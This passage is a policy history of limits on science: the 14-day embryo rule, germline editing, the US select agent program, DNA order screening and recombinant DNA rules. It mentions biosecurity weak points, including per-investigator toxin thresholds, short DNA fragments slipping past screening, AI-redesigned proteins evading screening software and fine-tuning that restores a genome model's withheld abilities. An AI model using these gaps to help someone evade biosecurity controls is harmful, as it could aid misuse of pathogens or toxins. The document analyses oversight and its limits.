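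The limit probably helped to win that vote. Montgomery points out that it let ministers tell worried members that older embryos were not under discussion. It also let the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), weigh the benefits of each project up to day 14, but no benefit could justify a licence after that. Only Parliament could change the limit. Members who cared about twinning and members who cared about pain could both accept day 14 without agreeing on why it mattered.

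Warnock explained in 2017 why her committee chose a number of days instead of a stage of development. With a stage limit, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that it was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14", Warnock wrote, and inspectors can read the laboratory's records. In Kaplow's terms, the committee preferred a rule to a standard. Parliament used both measures, so research must end when the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, not counting time in the freezer, whichever comes first. An embryo that develops quickly therefore gets fewer than 14 days.

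### The objection that any such line is arbitrary

Critics have attacked the limit as arbitrary since the committee proposed it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law should treat two acts differently only if there is a moral difference between them.
2. An embryo develops gradually, and nothing of moral importance changes between the end of day 14 and the start of day 15.
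3. The law nevertheless permits licensed research up to the end of day 14 and threatens up to ten years in prison after it.
4. The law therefore draws a distinction that it cannot justify, and a limit at any other day would have the same fault.

People with opposite aims can use this argument. Those who believe that embryos have full moral status from fertilisation may conclude that Parliament should ban the research, while those who believe that they have no moral status may conclude that it should drop the limit.

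Warnock concedes most of the second premise but rejects the first. Warnock wrote that the number was arbitrary only in that it "might have been a different number, though not very greatly different". The first premise may hold for a person judging a single act, but a law has to guide many people who disagree and let inspectors check what they did. If there are good reasons to stop somewhere between, say, day 10 and day 20, and no better way to choose within that range, then any day in it will do, and choosing one is better than setting no limit. *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, from the American advocacy group the Center for Genetics and Society, compares the rule to a speed limit. A driver at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 70, but that is not a reason to have no limit.

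This reply succeeds only if the range itself is justified. For people who think a day-old embryo already has a right to life, the acceptable range is zero days, however convenient it is to count to 14. They disagree with Warnock about the status of embryos, not the precision of the line.

Other defenders reject the second premise and argue that something important does happen around day 14. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021) point to the committee's argument that the embryo is a distinct individual and a potential person only after the streak appears. But *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, from the British charity Progress Educational Trust, calls the last chance of twinning an odd basis for such an important rule. An embryo's ability to divide does not prove that it wasn't already an individual, since a gardener can divide one plant into two. Even a definite individual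 may lack whatever gives people their moral importance, such as consciousness.

The two defences have different consequences for reform. If the limit rests on the need for a clear line somewhere in a range, Parliament can move it to another clear line for good reasons. If it rests on the embryo becoming an individual, a 28-day limit would defeat the rule's purpose by allowing research on embryos that had already become individuals.

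### When embryos reached the limit

The British limit stopped almost nobody for its first 26 years. Scientists in 1990 could keep embryos alive for only five or six days, and nobody had got past nine before 2016, according to Warnock. That year, teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos to about day 13 and then destroyed them. The Cambridge team would have broken the law by growing them past day 14. No US federal law set such a limit, but American institutions followed the rule anyway, and all still did in 2021, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Controversial New Guidelines Would Allow Experiments On More Mature Human Embryos*.

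The experiments revived a fear of the 1990 Act's opponents, who had predicted that scientists would respect the limit only until they could reach it. Warnock admitted in 2017 that this prediction had become more plausible, and advised against an extension for the time being. She thought scientists should first use the days they had just gained, because only a fixed limit can prevent a slippery slope. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) presents an opposing view of the limit as a possible "fence", where society stops to consider new evidence before deciding whether to go further. If that was the limit's purpose, a careful review should take place when scientists reach it.

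The public seemed less worried than Warnock. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people in Britain, 48 per cent favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep it at 14, 10 per cent wanted no embryo research and 23 per cent did not know.

In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, removed embryo research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work and set no new limit. Where national law allowed and the public broadly supported it, a specialised committee could consider whether a project justified a longer period. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who led the revision, argued that reviewers should judge each proposal on the value of the information and on whether scientists could get it another way, Courthouse News reported. In *Weekly reads* (2025), a post on a stem-cell blog, a long-standing member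 of the society calls the open-ended approach unnecessarily risky. British scientists still had to stop at 14 days because British law did not change.

More recent proposals return to a fixed number of days. In July 2025 a group of scientists and ethicists argued in the journal *Nature* for a limit of 28 days. By then the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, has closed, so researchers have a visible sign of when to stop. From about day 28 they can also study tissue from miscarriages and abortions, so they have less need for embryos in dishes. At present scientists can hardly observe the period between days 14 and 28, when miscarriage and defects of the heart and spine may begin.

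On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, recommended raising the legal maximum to 30 days. It describes its review as the most extensive since the limit became law. Scientists who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a stopping point for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of the licence. The law would still set a fixed ceiling, but stopping points between day 14 and day 30 would be decided case by case. Parliament would have to amend the Act first.

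| Days after fertilisation | What happens around then | Who has proposed or used this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The primitive streak is about to appear, and twinning is nearly over | British law since 1990 |
| 17 | Early neural development begins | The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, in evidence to Warnock's committee |
| 22 to 23 | The central nervous system begins to form | An option that Warnock's committee considered |
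| 28 | The neural tube closes | The 2025 proposal in *Nature* |
| 30 | Early organs are forming | The Nuffield Council in 2026 |

The ethicist Anna Smajdor objected to the new proposal in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She noted that scientists accepted the limit when it restricted them very little, and began to ask for more time once it could affect them. The public hears about the benefits of an extension mainly from scientists, who also gain most directly from one. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, welcomed the report and praised the council for deliberately including under-represented groups and people with experience of the technologies and treatments involved. She considered 110 people a normal size for a citizens' summit.

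Smajdor's history is correct, and it weakens any claim that 26 years of obedience proved the rule was strong. Since 2016, however, the limit has restricted research that scientists wanted to do, and no British or American laboratory is known to have broken it. The benefits of growing embryos past 14 days are harder to judge. Blackshaw and Rodger doubt that an embryo in a dish would develop at these later stages as it would in a womb, and nobody can settle the question without growing some. The supply of embryos may also restrict the work. British IVF patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019, according to the council's 2025 briefing.

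### Embryo models and the failure of the calendar

A limit counted in days works poorly for embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells, because the models do not start from fertilisation. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew one that resembled a 14-day embryo after only eight days in culture. Under a 14-day limit, the team could have continued well past the stage at which work on an ordinary embryo must stop.

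British law did not regulate these models in 2026. Laboratories could follow a voluntary code that the University of Cambridge's reproduction centre and the Progress Educational Trust published in 2024. In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics warned that a voluntary system might lose public trust if, for example, a model became able to feel pain. It still advised against treating models as embryos, noting that a similar interpretation of Australian law had effectively halted the research there.

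The council wanted Parliament to distinguish models from embryos, try out flexible supervision and ban anyone from implanting a model in a person or an animal for reproduction. The stem-cell society's guidelines already forbid implantation. Both bodies therefore chose to ban implantation and rely on judgement to regulate laboratory research, the same division that British law makes for cloned embryos. They have not agreed on what should replace the day limit. In September 2026, the developmental biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for this research in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (reported by Starr, 2026). A rule based on such features would suit the models better than a day limit, but inspectors would have to examine the model itself, which Warnock chose a fixed number of days to avoid.

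### Heritable genome editing, a ban that may be temporary

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that the resulting child can pass on. Britain regulates it much like cloning. In 2016 the HFEA licensed scientists at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit embryos for research, within the 14-day limit. The Act forbids placing an edited embryo in a woman. Dozens of countries have laws against changing the human germline, the cells that carry DNA to the next generation, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *On the 14-Day Rule and Other Limits*.

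In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls he had gene-edited as embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent transmission from father to child by washing the sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and the cells of at least one twin carried a mixture of changes. A third edited child was born in 2019. China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos but no specific criminal law, so a court convicted He of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

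Scientists disagreed over whether the ban should be permanent. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on making genetically modified children, perhaps for five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally and found broad agreement at home. Opponents of a moratorium feared that it would be hard to lift and preferred strict conditions for the first uses. In 2020 a commission of the American science academies and Britain's Royal Society proposed conditions that would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child of their own, and only after scientists could edit embryos reliably.

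The commission's conditions resemble a threshold because they depend on the severity of a disease and the accuracy of a technique, but nobody has agreed on the cutoffs. Scientists would have to decide how many unintended changes are acceptable and how to find them in an embryo of a few cells, when testing a cell can destroy it. Cloning raises the same safety problem, but genome editing has a stronger medical purpose in the rare cases where parents cannot have a healthy child by choosing among their embryos. This may explain why proposals on embryo editing tend to include conditions for allowing it, while proposals on cloning rarely do.

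In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Later that year, American start-ups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced research into editing embryos to prevent disease. They could not lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States without the FDA's permission. Since 2015 Congress has used annual spending laws to forbid the agency to consider any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. The restriction applies to the agency's funds, but it also stops privately funded clinics because they need the agency's permission. It lapses unless Congress renews it, so it has the legal form of a moratorium.

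Britain has made one exception to its ban. In 2015 Parliament allowed the HFEA to license mitochondrial donation. Doctors move the nuclear DNA of an egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, which daughters pass on to their children. The law allows the procedure only when there is a significant risk of serious mitochondrial disease, and each family needed separate approval. Doctors in Newcastle reported in July 2025 that eight babies had been born after it. In 2026 it was still illegal in Britain to edit the nuclear DNA of an embryo that is to become a child.

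## Dangerous pathogens: the select agent list

The American list of select agents contains 63 organisms and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program registers the organisations that hold them and must approve everyone who handles them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, apart from those under the program.

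### From mail-order plague to a law on possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist from Ohio, used somebody else's credentials to order three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, from a Maryland repository that supplies microbes to scientists. According to HeraldNet, he might have succeeded if he had not called a few days later to ask about his order. The employee who took the call became suspicious, and federal agents reached Harris's home the day after the vials arrived. *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, in The Spokesman-Review, reported that police seized the vials while the cells were still freeze-dried and harmless.

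At the time, buyers of human pathogens did not have to register, and nobody had to report a transfer to the federal government. A man who ordered plague bacteria pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. His crime was lying to the supplier, since an honest order would have been legal.

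Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and register the laboratories that transferred them. The law covered transfers, the route Larry Wayne Harris had used, but not possession, so a laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped it did not have to register.

The anthrax letters of 2001 drew attention to that gap. At a hearing that November, Senator Dianne Feinstein said nobody knew how many laboratories had the listed agents (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Germs, Toxins and Terror*, 2002). The USA PATRIOT Act, passed a few weeks earlier, had made it a crime to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justified. This applied the general purpose criterion of the Biological Weapons Convention to individuals. The Act also barred some people, such as those with serious criminal convictions,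 from having listed agents at all. Feinstein objected that prosecutors still had to show why an owner should not have a pathogen.

Her own bill would have banned private individuals from possessing listed agents and required laboratories to obtain a certificate. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 took a similar approach. It extended registration from transfers to possession and use, and made unregistered possession a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. It also gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers over diseases of animals and plants.

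### Why Congress did not forbid the work

Laboratories had legitimate reasons to possess these pathogens, even if Feinstein could think of "no legitimate reason" for ordinary people to have them. Most of the listed diseases occur naturally, so hospitals encounter them regardless of the law. In 2024 laboratories reported 1,484 identifications of listed agents in samples from patients, animals and other sources, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Under a complete ban on possession, a hospital that correctly diagnosed plague would have been breaking the law. Researchers also need the live organism to test whether a vaccine or an antibiotic works against it. The 2002 law therefore required regulators to keep listed agents available for research and education, and to disrupt existing projects as little as possible.

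Smallpox supports this explanation. The disease no longer occurs, so no doctor needs to diagnose or treat it. Governments have agreed through the World Health Organization to keep the virus at only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Since 2004, American law has set a minimum sentence of 25 years for possessing it without authority. These rules are much closer to a ban than those for anthrax or plague. Even so, both countries have kept their stocks, partly to test new drugs and vaccines.

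### What goes on the list

For agents that threaten people, the 2002 law requires officials to consider how each agent affects health, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The version of the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* in force since January 2025 has 36 entries for agents and toxins that threaten people, 19 for those that threaten animals or plants, and eight for those that threaten both people and animals.

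The 2024 review removed African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen from the list, along with the three *Brucella* species, according to the Federal Register. The CDC (2024) declined to add hantaviruses, which rodents carry, and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, which has the strictest rules. The 15 agents in Tier 1, including those that cause anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox, pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or severe economic damage.

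### One laboratory and one bacterium

Suppose a laboratory at an unregistered hospital grows a bacterium from a sick hunter and identifies it as *Francisella tularensis*, the cause of tularaemia and a Tier 1 agent. The hospital must notify the program and then destroy the sample, send it to a registered laboratory or register itself. It sends the sample to a registered state laboratory.

A university team wants the strain for research on antibiotics. The university has never registered, so it submits a form that lists the agent, the people who will have access, the rooms and the planned experiments. It also appoints a "responsible official" to answer for compliance. The review may be slow. Of the 15 new applications that the program reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them in 2019.

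The FBI checks each member of the team against electronic records. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, which lasts three years. That year the FBI identified 18 applicants whom the law barred, including seven for unlawful immigration status, six for serious convictions and three for illegal drug use. The check can't detect what a scientist with a clean record intends to do.

The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins had died in 2008 without standing trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. In 2010 President Barack Obama ordered stricter protection for the most dangerous agents, which were designated Tier 1 in 2012. A university that holds Tier 1 agents must keep assessing its staff after the FBI check, and staff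 must report changes in themselves or their colleagues that might make someone unsuitable.

Tier 1 also requires at least three physical barriers around the bacterium. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers would delay an intruder until they got there. Inspectors visit to confirm all this before the program issues a certificate. The university needs that certificate before it can ask permission to receive the strain from the state laboratory.

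The team's certificate covers only the work it has described. The team would need separate approval to make the bacterium resistant to a drug that doctors rely on, which is one of three kinds of "restricted experiment". Another is combining the 2003 SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19 in ways that transfer genes for virulence. The third is making DNA that encodes a listed toxin so potent that less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals in a test. Only botulinum toxin currently meets that threshold. The program received two requests in 2024, both for botulinum, and approved them. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) reports that the program had prevented about ten restricted experiments by late 2021.

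If a contaminated needle pricks a team member, the university must report it immediately. It must also report any vial it cannot account for. Inspectors may return unannounced, and the registration comes up for renewal after three years. When the project ends, the university can withdraw only after it documents that it has destroyed the bacteria or transferred them to another registered laboratory.

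### Toxins have numbers

Toxins are the only part of the list with quantity thresholds. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance*, the rules do not apply to a researcher who holds no more than 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, 500 milligrams of saxitoxin, 1 gram of ricin or 10 grams of T-2 toxin, which is produced by mould. Researchers may hold larger amounts if they follow the rules.

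The limit applies to each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, and not to the institution. A university with 20 such scientists could hold 20 grams of ricin without registering if none of them had more than one gram. If one scientist gave a colleague enough to put the colleague over the limit, the colleague and the university would both break the rules. The American limit for ricin is far below the Chemical Weapons Convention's 100 grams a year because it is meant to stop small attacks.

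Listed bacteria and viruses have no exempt quantity because they multiply. DNA that can produce a listed toxin has no exempt quantity either, because a laboratory can put the gene into bacteria and make more.

### What the rules cost

Microbiologists feared that the laws of 2001 and 2002 would drive scientists away from the diseases that most needed study. Dias and colleagues tested this in a 2010 paper in *PNAS*. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium not on the list, as a control.

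Both fields grew after 2002, with more papers each year, more scientists writing them, and more collaboration between organisations. However, each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding as before. Authors also left both fields faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers.

The study does not show how much of the extra cost came from regulation. Federal spending on biodefence rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and much of the new money went to projects that would take years to produce papers. A rush of money can raise the cost per paper even if the rules stay the same. It can also hide scientists' reluctance, because generous grants attract newcomers while others leave. The results rule out a collapse in research, but not a substantial burden from regulation.

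The number of registered organisations fell from 521 at the end of 2003 to 234 in 2022, while the number of approved people rose (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023). Some laboratories probably gave up their samples to avoid the rules, and others no longer needed to register once their agents left the list. Having fewer sites makes them easier to guard and inspect, but leaves fewer places ready to study an outbreak.

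### What the rules achieved

The program reports no confirmed theft from a registered organisation since 2003 and no death among laboratory workers. By 2023 it had received almost 3,600 reports of releases, a term that includes needle pricks and spills, and three of these releases had led to illness. These results are encouraging, but thefts and deaths would probably have been rare without the program too. A theft could also go unnoticed, because a thief could take a few cells and leave the vial in place.

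Enforcement offers more direct evidence. The program had suspended or revoked about ten registrations by 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered. Anderson-Samways and Acharya infer that risky practices would have been more common without the program. Some violations went unreported at first. For example, Texas A&M University did not promptly report that a worker had caught brucellosis in 2006, and later paid a $1 million fine.

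Many accidents happen outside registered laboratories. In 2024, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment after possible exposure, and 876 of them were at unregistered organisations. These are often hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff may open a sample on an ordinary bench before anyone knows what it contains. Registration can do little to prevent this, because the duty to register depends on knowing which organism is present.

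The same dependence on knowledge contributed to the program's most embarrassing failure. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that irradiated spores to kill them and shipped them for research and detector testing. For about a decade, Dugway had been shipping batches in which some spores survived. The Pentagon traced suspect material to nearly 200 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine other countries, but nobody fell ill.

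Dead spores are exempt from the select agent rules. Once Dugway wrongly classified its spores as dead, it could send them by commercial courier to laboratories that had no registration, no FBI checks and no reason to take precautions. A Pentagon review found that the military lacked a sound common standard for killing spores and testing whether any had survived. Since 2017 the regulations have required laboratories to validate their methods of killing listed agents before they treat the material as exempt.

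Old samples can also go unregistered because nobody remembers them. In 2014 workers found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington. Officials have counted at least 100 discoveries of listed agents at unregistered facilities since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a training company's summary of a federal notice.

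### How agents leave the list

If a new vaccine makes a disease much less dangerous, keeping its pathogen on the list may no longer be justified. In *Trimming tiers* (2025), Wells, Grisham and Parker found no published criteria for removing an agent. Officials had changed Tier 1 only twice since 2012, adding an agent each time.

Wells and colleagues then compared the 15 Tier 1 agents with the rest of the list. Treatments were available for 73 per cent of Tier 1 agents but only 12.5 per cent of the others. A treatable disease should be less of a threat, but governments probably paid for treatments against the agents they feared most. Countries had tried to make weapons from 80 per cent of the Tier 1 agents, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Plague remains in Tier 1 although modern sanitation and antibiotics are very effective against it.

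They argue that the list can perpetuate itself. Strict rules discourage research, and without research nobody can show that an agent has become less dangerous. They propose publishing target values for criteria such as mortality and the availability of vaccines. An agent that met the targets would get a fresh review. They compare this with the US list of endangered species, where officials use the same criteria to add and remove species.

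Their criticism applies better to Tier 1 than to the whole list, which fell from 79 agents in 2008 to 66 in 2012 and has since lost a few more. They also welcome the clearer reasons officials gave in the 2024 review. Caution may explain some of the delay. Officials who remove an agent too early could be blamed for an attack, while few people notice research that never took place.

### Organisms the list does not name

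A laboratory could alter an unlisted virus to spread more easily, and the result might be more dangerous than anything in Tier 1 yet not require registration. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this the program's main weakness, because engineered pathogens could cause the largest disasters.

Officials have partly dealt with the problem by adding descriptions to the list. The entry for Newcastle disease, which affects poultry, covers only strains that score at least 0.7 on a test of severity in day-old chicks or have a genetic sequence typical of dangerous strains. The entry for the 1918 influenza virus covers reconstructed versions, and another covers the SARS combinations that also count as restricted experiments. The rules also cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of certain listed viruses, even if the virus is absent. These entries are more flexible than names, but each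 is still based on a pathogen officials already know.

A more ambitious approach would be to regulate any organism whose genes make it dangerous. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that scientists could not predict a pathogen's behaviour from its genetic sequence reliably enough for regulation. Whether a virus spreads between people depends on many genes acting together and on the host. The committee thought sequences could still help define which organisms count as agents already on the list.

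Canada instead combines a list with a judgement of risk. Laboratories need a licence for potentially dangerous work, including work with newly engineered pathogens, and applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them. In Kaplow's terms, Canada has added a standard to a rule. This covers more dangerous work, but experts disagree about the risks of pathogens that don't exist yet, and two applicants could assess the same experiment differently. The United States moved in a similar direction in 2026 with a policy on dangerous research that goes beyond lists.

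### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer is trying to build. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook University in New York made infectious poliovirus from pieces of DNA bought from a supplier. They worked from the virus's published sequence and did not need a sample. Poliovirus is not a select agent, so the list would not have covered the finished virus either.

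A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If a stretch matches a pathogen more closely than anything harmless, staff ask who the customer is and why they want it. They may then fill the order, refuse it or contact the authorities.

Federal guidance from 2010 set a length threshold for screening DNA orders, asking suppliers to look for matches of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. The Stony Brook team had used pieces of about 70 letters, so a buyer could have avoided the check by ordering short pieces and joining them. Revised guidance in 2023 asked suppliers to move to 50 letters by October 2026. It also asked them to look beyond the select agent list for other sequences known to make organisms harmful.

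A shorter limit catches more evasion but raises more false alarms. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, so two will almost never match by chance. However, harmless microbes share genes with their dangerous relatives, and a short stretch may not distinguish them. Checking each false alarm takes staff time, so a supplier that skips the checks can sell more cheaply.

That gives careful suppliers a reason to want a legal requirement, but the federal guidance is voluntary. A 2024 White House framework would have required scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Neither the guidance nor the framework required companies to screen orders from private customers.

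AI has made screening by sequence comparison less reliable, because a protein can keep its function even when much of its sequence changes. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and ran the new sequences through suppliers' screening software. Some programs missed many of them. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the test did not show whether the designs were harmful.

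### Restricting the data that train AI

Another proposal would control information about pathogens before AI developers can use it. In February 2026 researchers writing in *Science* proposed a scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest levels would cover new experimental results that link changes in a virus's genes to dangerous traits, such as spreading between people. Approved scientists could work with these data on secure computers.

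Some developers already choose to leave out such data. Evo 2's developers trained the AI model on DNA from across the living world but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, and the model performed poorly on them. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) shows that further training on sequences of viruses that infect people restored some of the missing ability. Those sequences are available for anyone to download, and regulators cannot recall them.

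The proposal therefore focuses on unpublished results. Measuring what a mutation does in the laboratory is slow and expensive, so restricting access to those measurements could delay someone who already has the sequences. The restrictions would also delay vaccine researchers, who need the same measurements to anticipate how a virus might change. Officials would have to decide which data were dangerous before anyone knew what a future model could learn from them.

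## Two rules that changed form: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

The select agent list mainly controls who may hold an organism. Two other sets of American rules control experiments, and both have changed form. In 1974 scientists agreed to stop some gene-splicing experiments, and within eight years the government was allowing nearly all of them under graded safety rules. The rules for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous became stricter instead. Officials began reviewing these experiments in 2012, and in July 2026 the US government refused to fund the riskiest.

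### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected that the bacteria might escape, settle in people and spread tumour genes. Berg put the experiment off. Two years later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found a much easier way to splice DNA and grow it in *E. coli*, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had postponed.

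In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The authors admitted that the danger was only possible and that they had few data. They wanted the pause to last until somebody had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

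No law backed this moratorium, yet no scientist is known to have broken it. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of their leaders knew one another. The pause was also short. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it.

At Asilomar, James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium, while others thought the risks were still unknown. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for any harm. The biologist Sydney Brenner helped break the deadlock by promoting the idea that scientists could weaken the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants could then agree on how many barriers an experiment needed without having to agree on whether it was safe.

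The closing statement of the 1975 Asilomar conference recommended matching containment to the estimated risk. It also named experiments that should not be done with the containment then available, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers had kept biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but meant that the rules dealt almost entirely with accidents.

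### Containment in steps

NIH turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with standard safety practices, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered air. They also graded the bacteria, starting with EK1, the standard K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 strains had to be so weak that fewer than one in 100 million cells would preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory, and EK3 strains had to pass further tests in animals.

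A scientist looked up the source of the DNA to find the required combination. Random pieces of frog DNA generally needed P2 and an EK2 strain, while those of human DNA needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. The rules used kinship to humans as a proxy for risk, on the theory that a tumour virus hidden in human DNA would be the most dangerous to people.

The 1976 guidelines still banned some experiments at every level of containment. Scientists could not copy DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, insert genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or deliberately release recombinant organisms. The guidelines also limited cultures that made harmful products to ten litres, because a larger volume was more likely to escape, but NIH could grant exceptions to this limit for work that directly benefited society.

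NIH enforced the guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants. Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines, though most said they would follow them. Even for the forbidden experiments, the only legal restriction was a bar on funding.

### What relaxed the guidelines

The guidelines soon looked too strict for the risk. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told NIH they agreed that inserting DNA could not turn E. coli K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and could barely survive in the human gut. Biologists also discovered that year that many animal genes contain interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove. Bacteria that picked up a raw piece of animal DNA would therefore rarely make a working protein from it.

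NIH scientists then tested the fear that had stopped Berg. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. This was good evidence about one virus in one weakened host but little evidence about other bacteria, and critics complained that NIH was generalising from K-12.

There was pressure both to tighten the rules and to loosen them. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, until a panel of residents recommended allowing them with extra precautions. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in the next two years. Microbiologists lobbied against them, citing the Falmouth findings, and Congress passed none. Meanwhile, companies were discovering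 how valuable the technique was. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, the British biological defence site, because it needed a P4 laboratory to try to copy the human insulin gene. Genentech, a Californian start-up, built the gene from chemicals instead, which required less containment, and had bacteria making human insulin the same year.

NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments in 1979 and again in 1980. In 1982 it replaced the remaining prohibitions with case-by-case approval. The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial competition and scientists' wish to avoid legislation mattered more than the new evidence, which addressed only some of the original concerns. The evidence probably determined which rules NIH relaxed first, since it started with those for work on E. coli K-12, but the speed of the changes is hard to explain without the lobbying and the production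 of human insulin in bacteria.

By 2026 the use of recombinant DNA had become a poor guide to how dangerous research was. The guidelines covered research on a harmless bacterium with an added gene but not on an unaltered virus that kills people. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace them with rules on all "biohazards" that pose a known or potential risk to human health. These would include natural pathogens that cause human disease, toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that spread disease) and genetically modified organisms other than plants. The investigator, the institution or the federal government would oversee the research, depending on the risk.

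The draft would cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. Institutions now register their biosafety committees and update NIH every year. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), they would instead give a written assurance that lasts four years and needs the agency's approval. The public comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the rules would start six months after NIH publishes a final version. The rules would still use triggers, but would base them on the hazard and no longer on how scientists made the organism.

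### Bird flu that spreads through the air

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread without direct contact. The scientists wanted to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that somebody would use the methods to recreate it.

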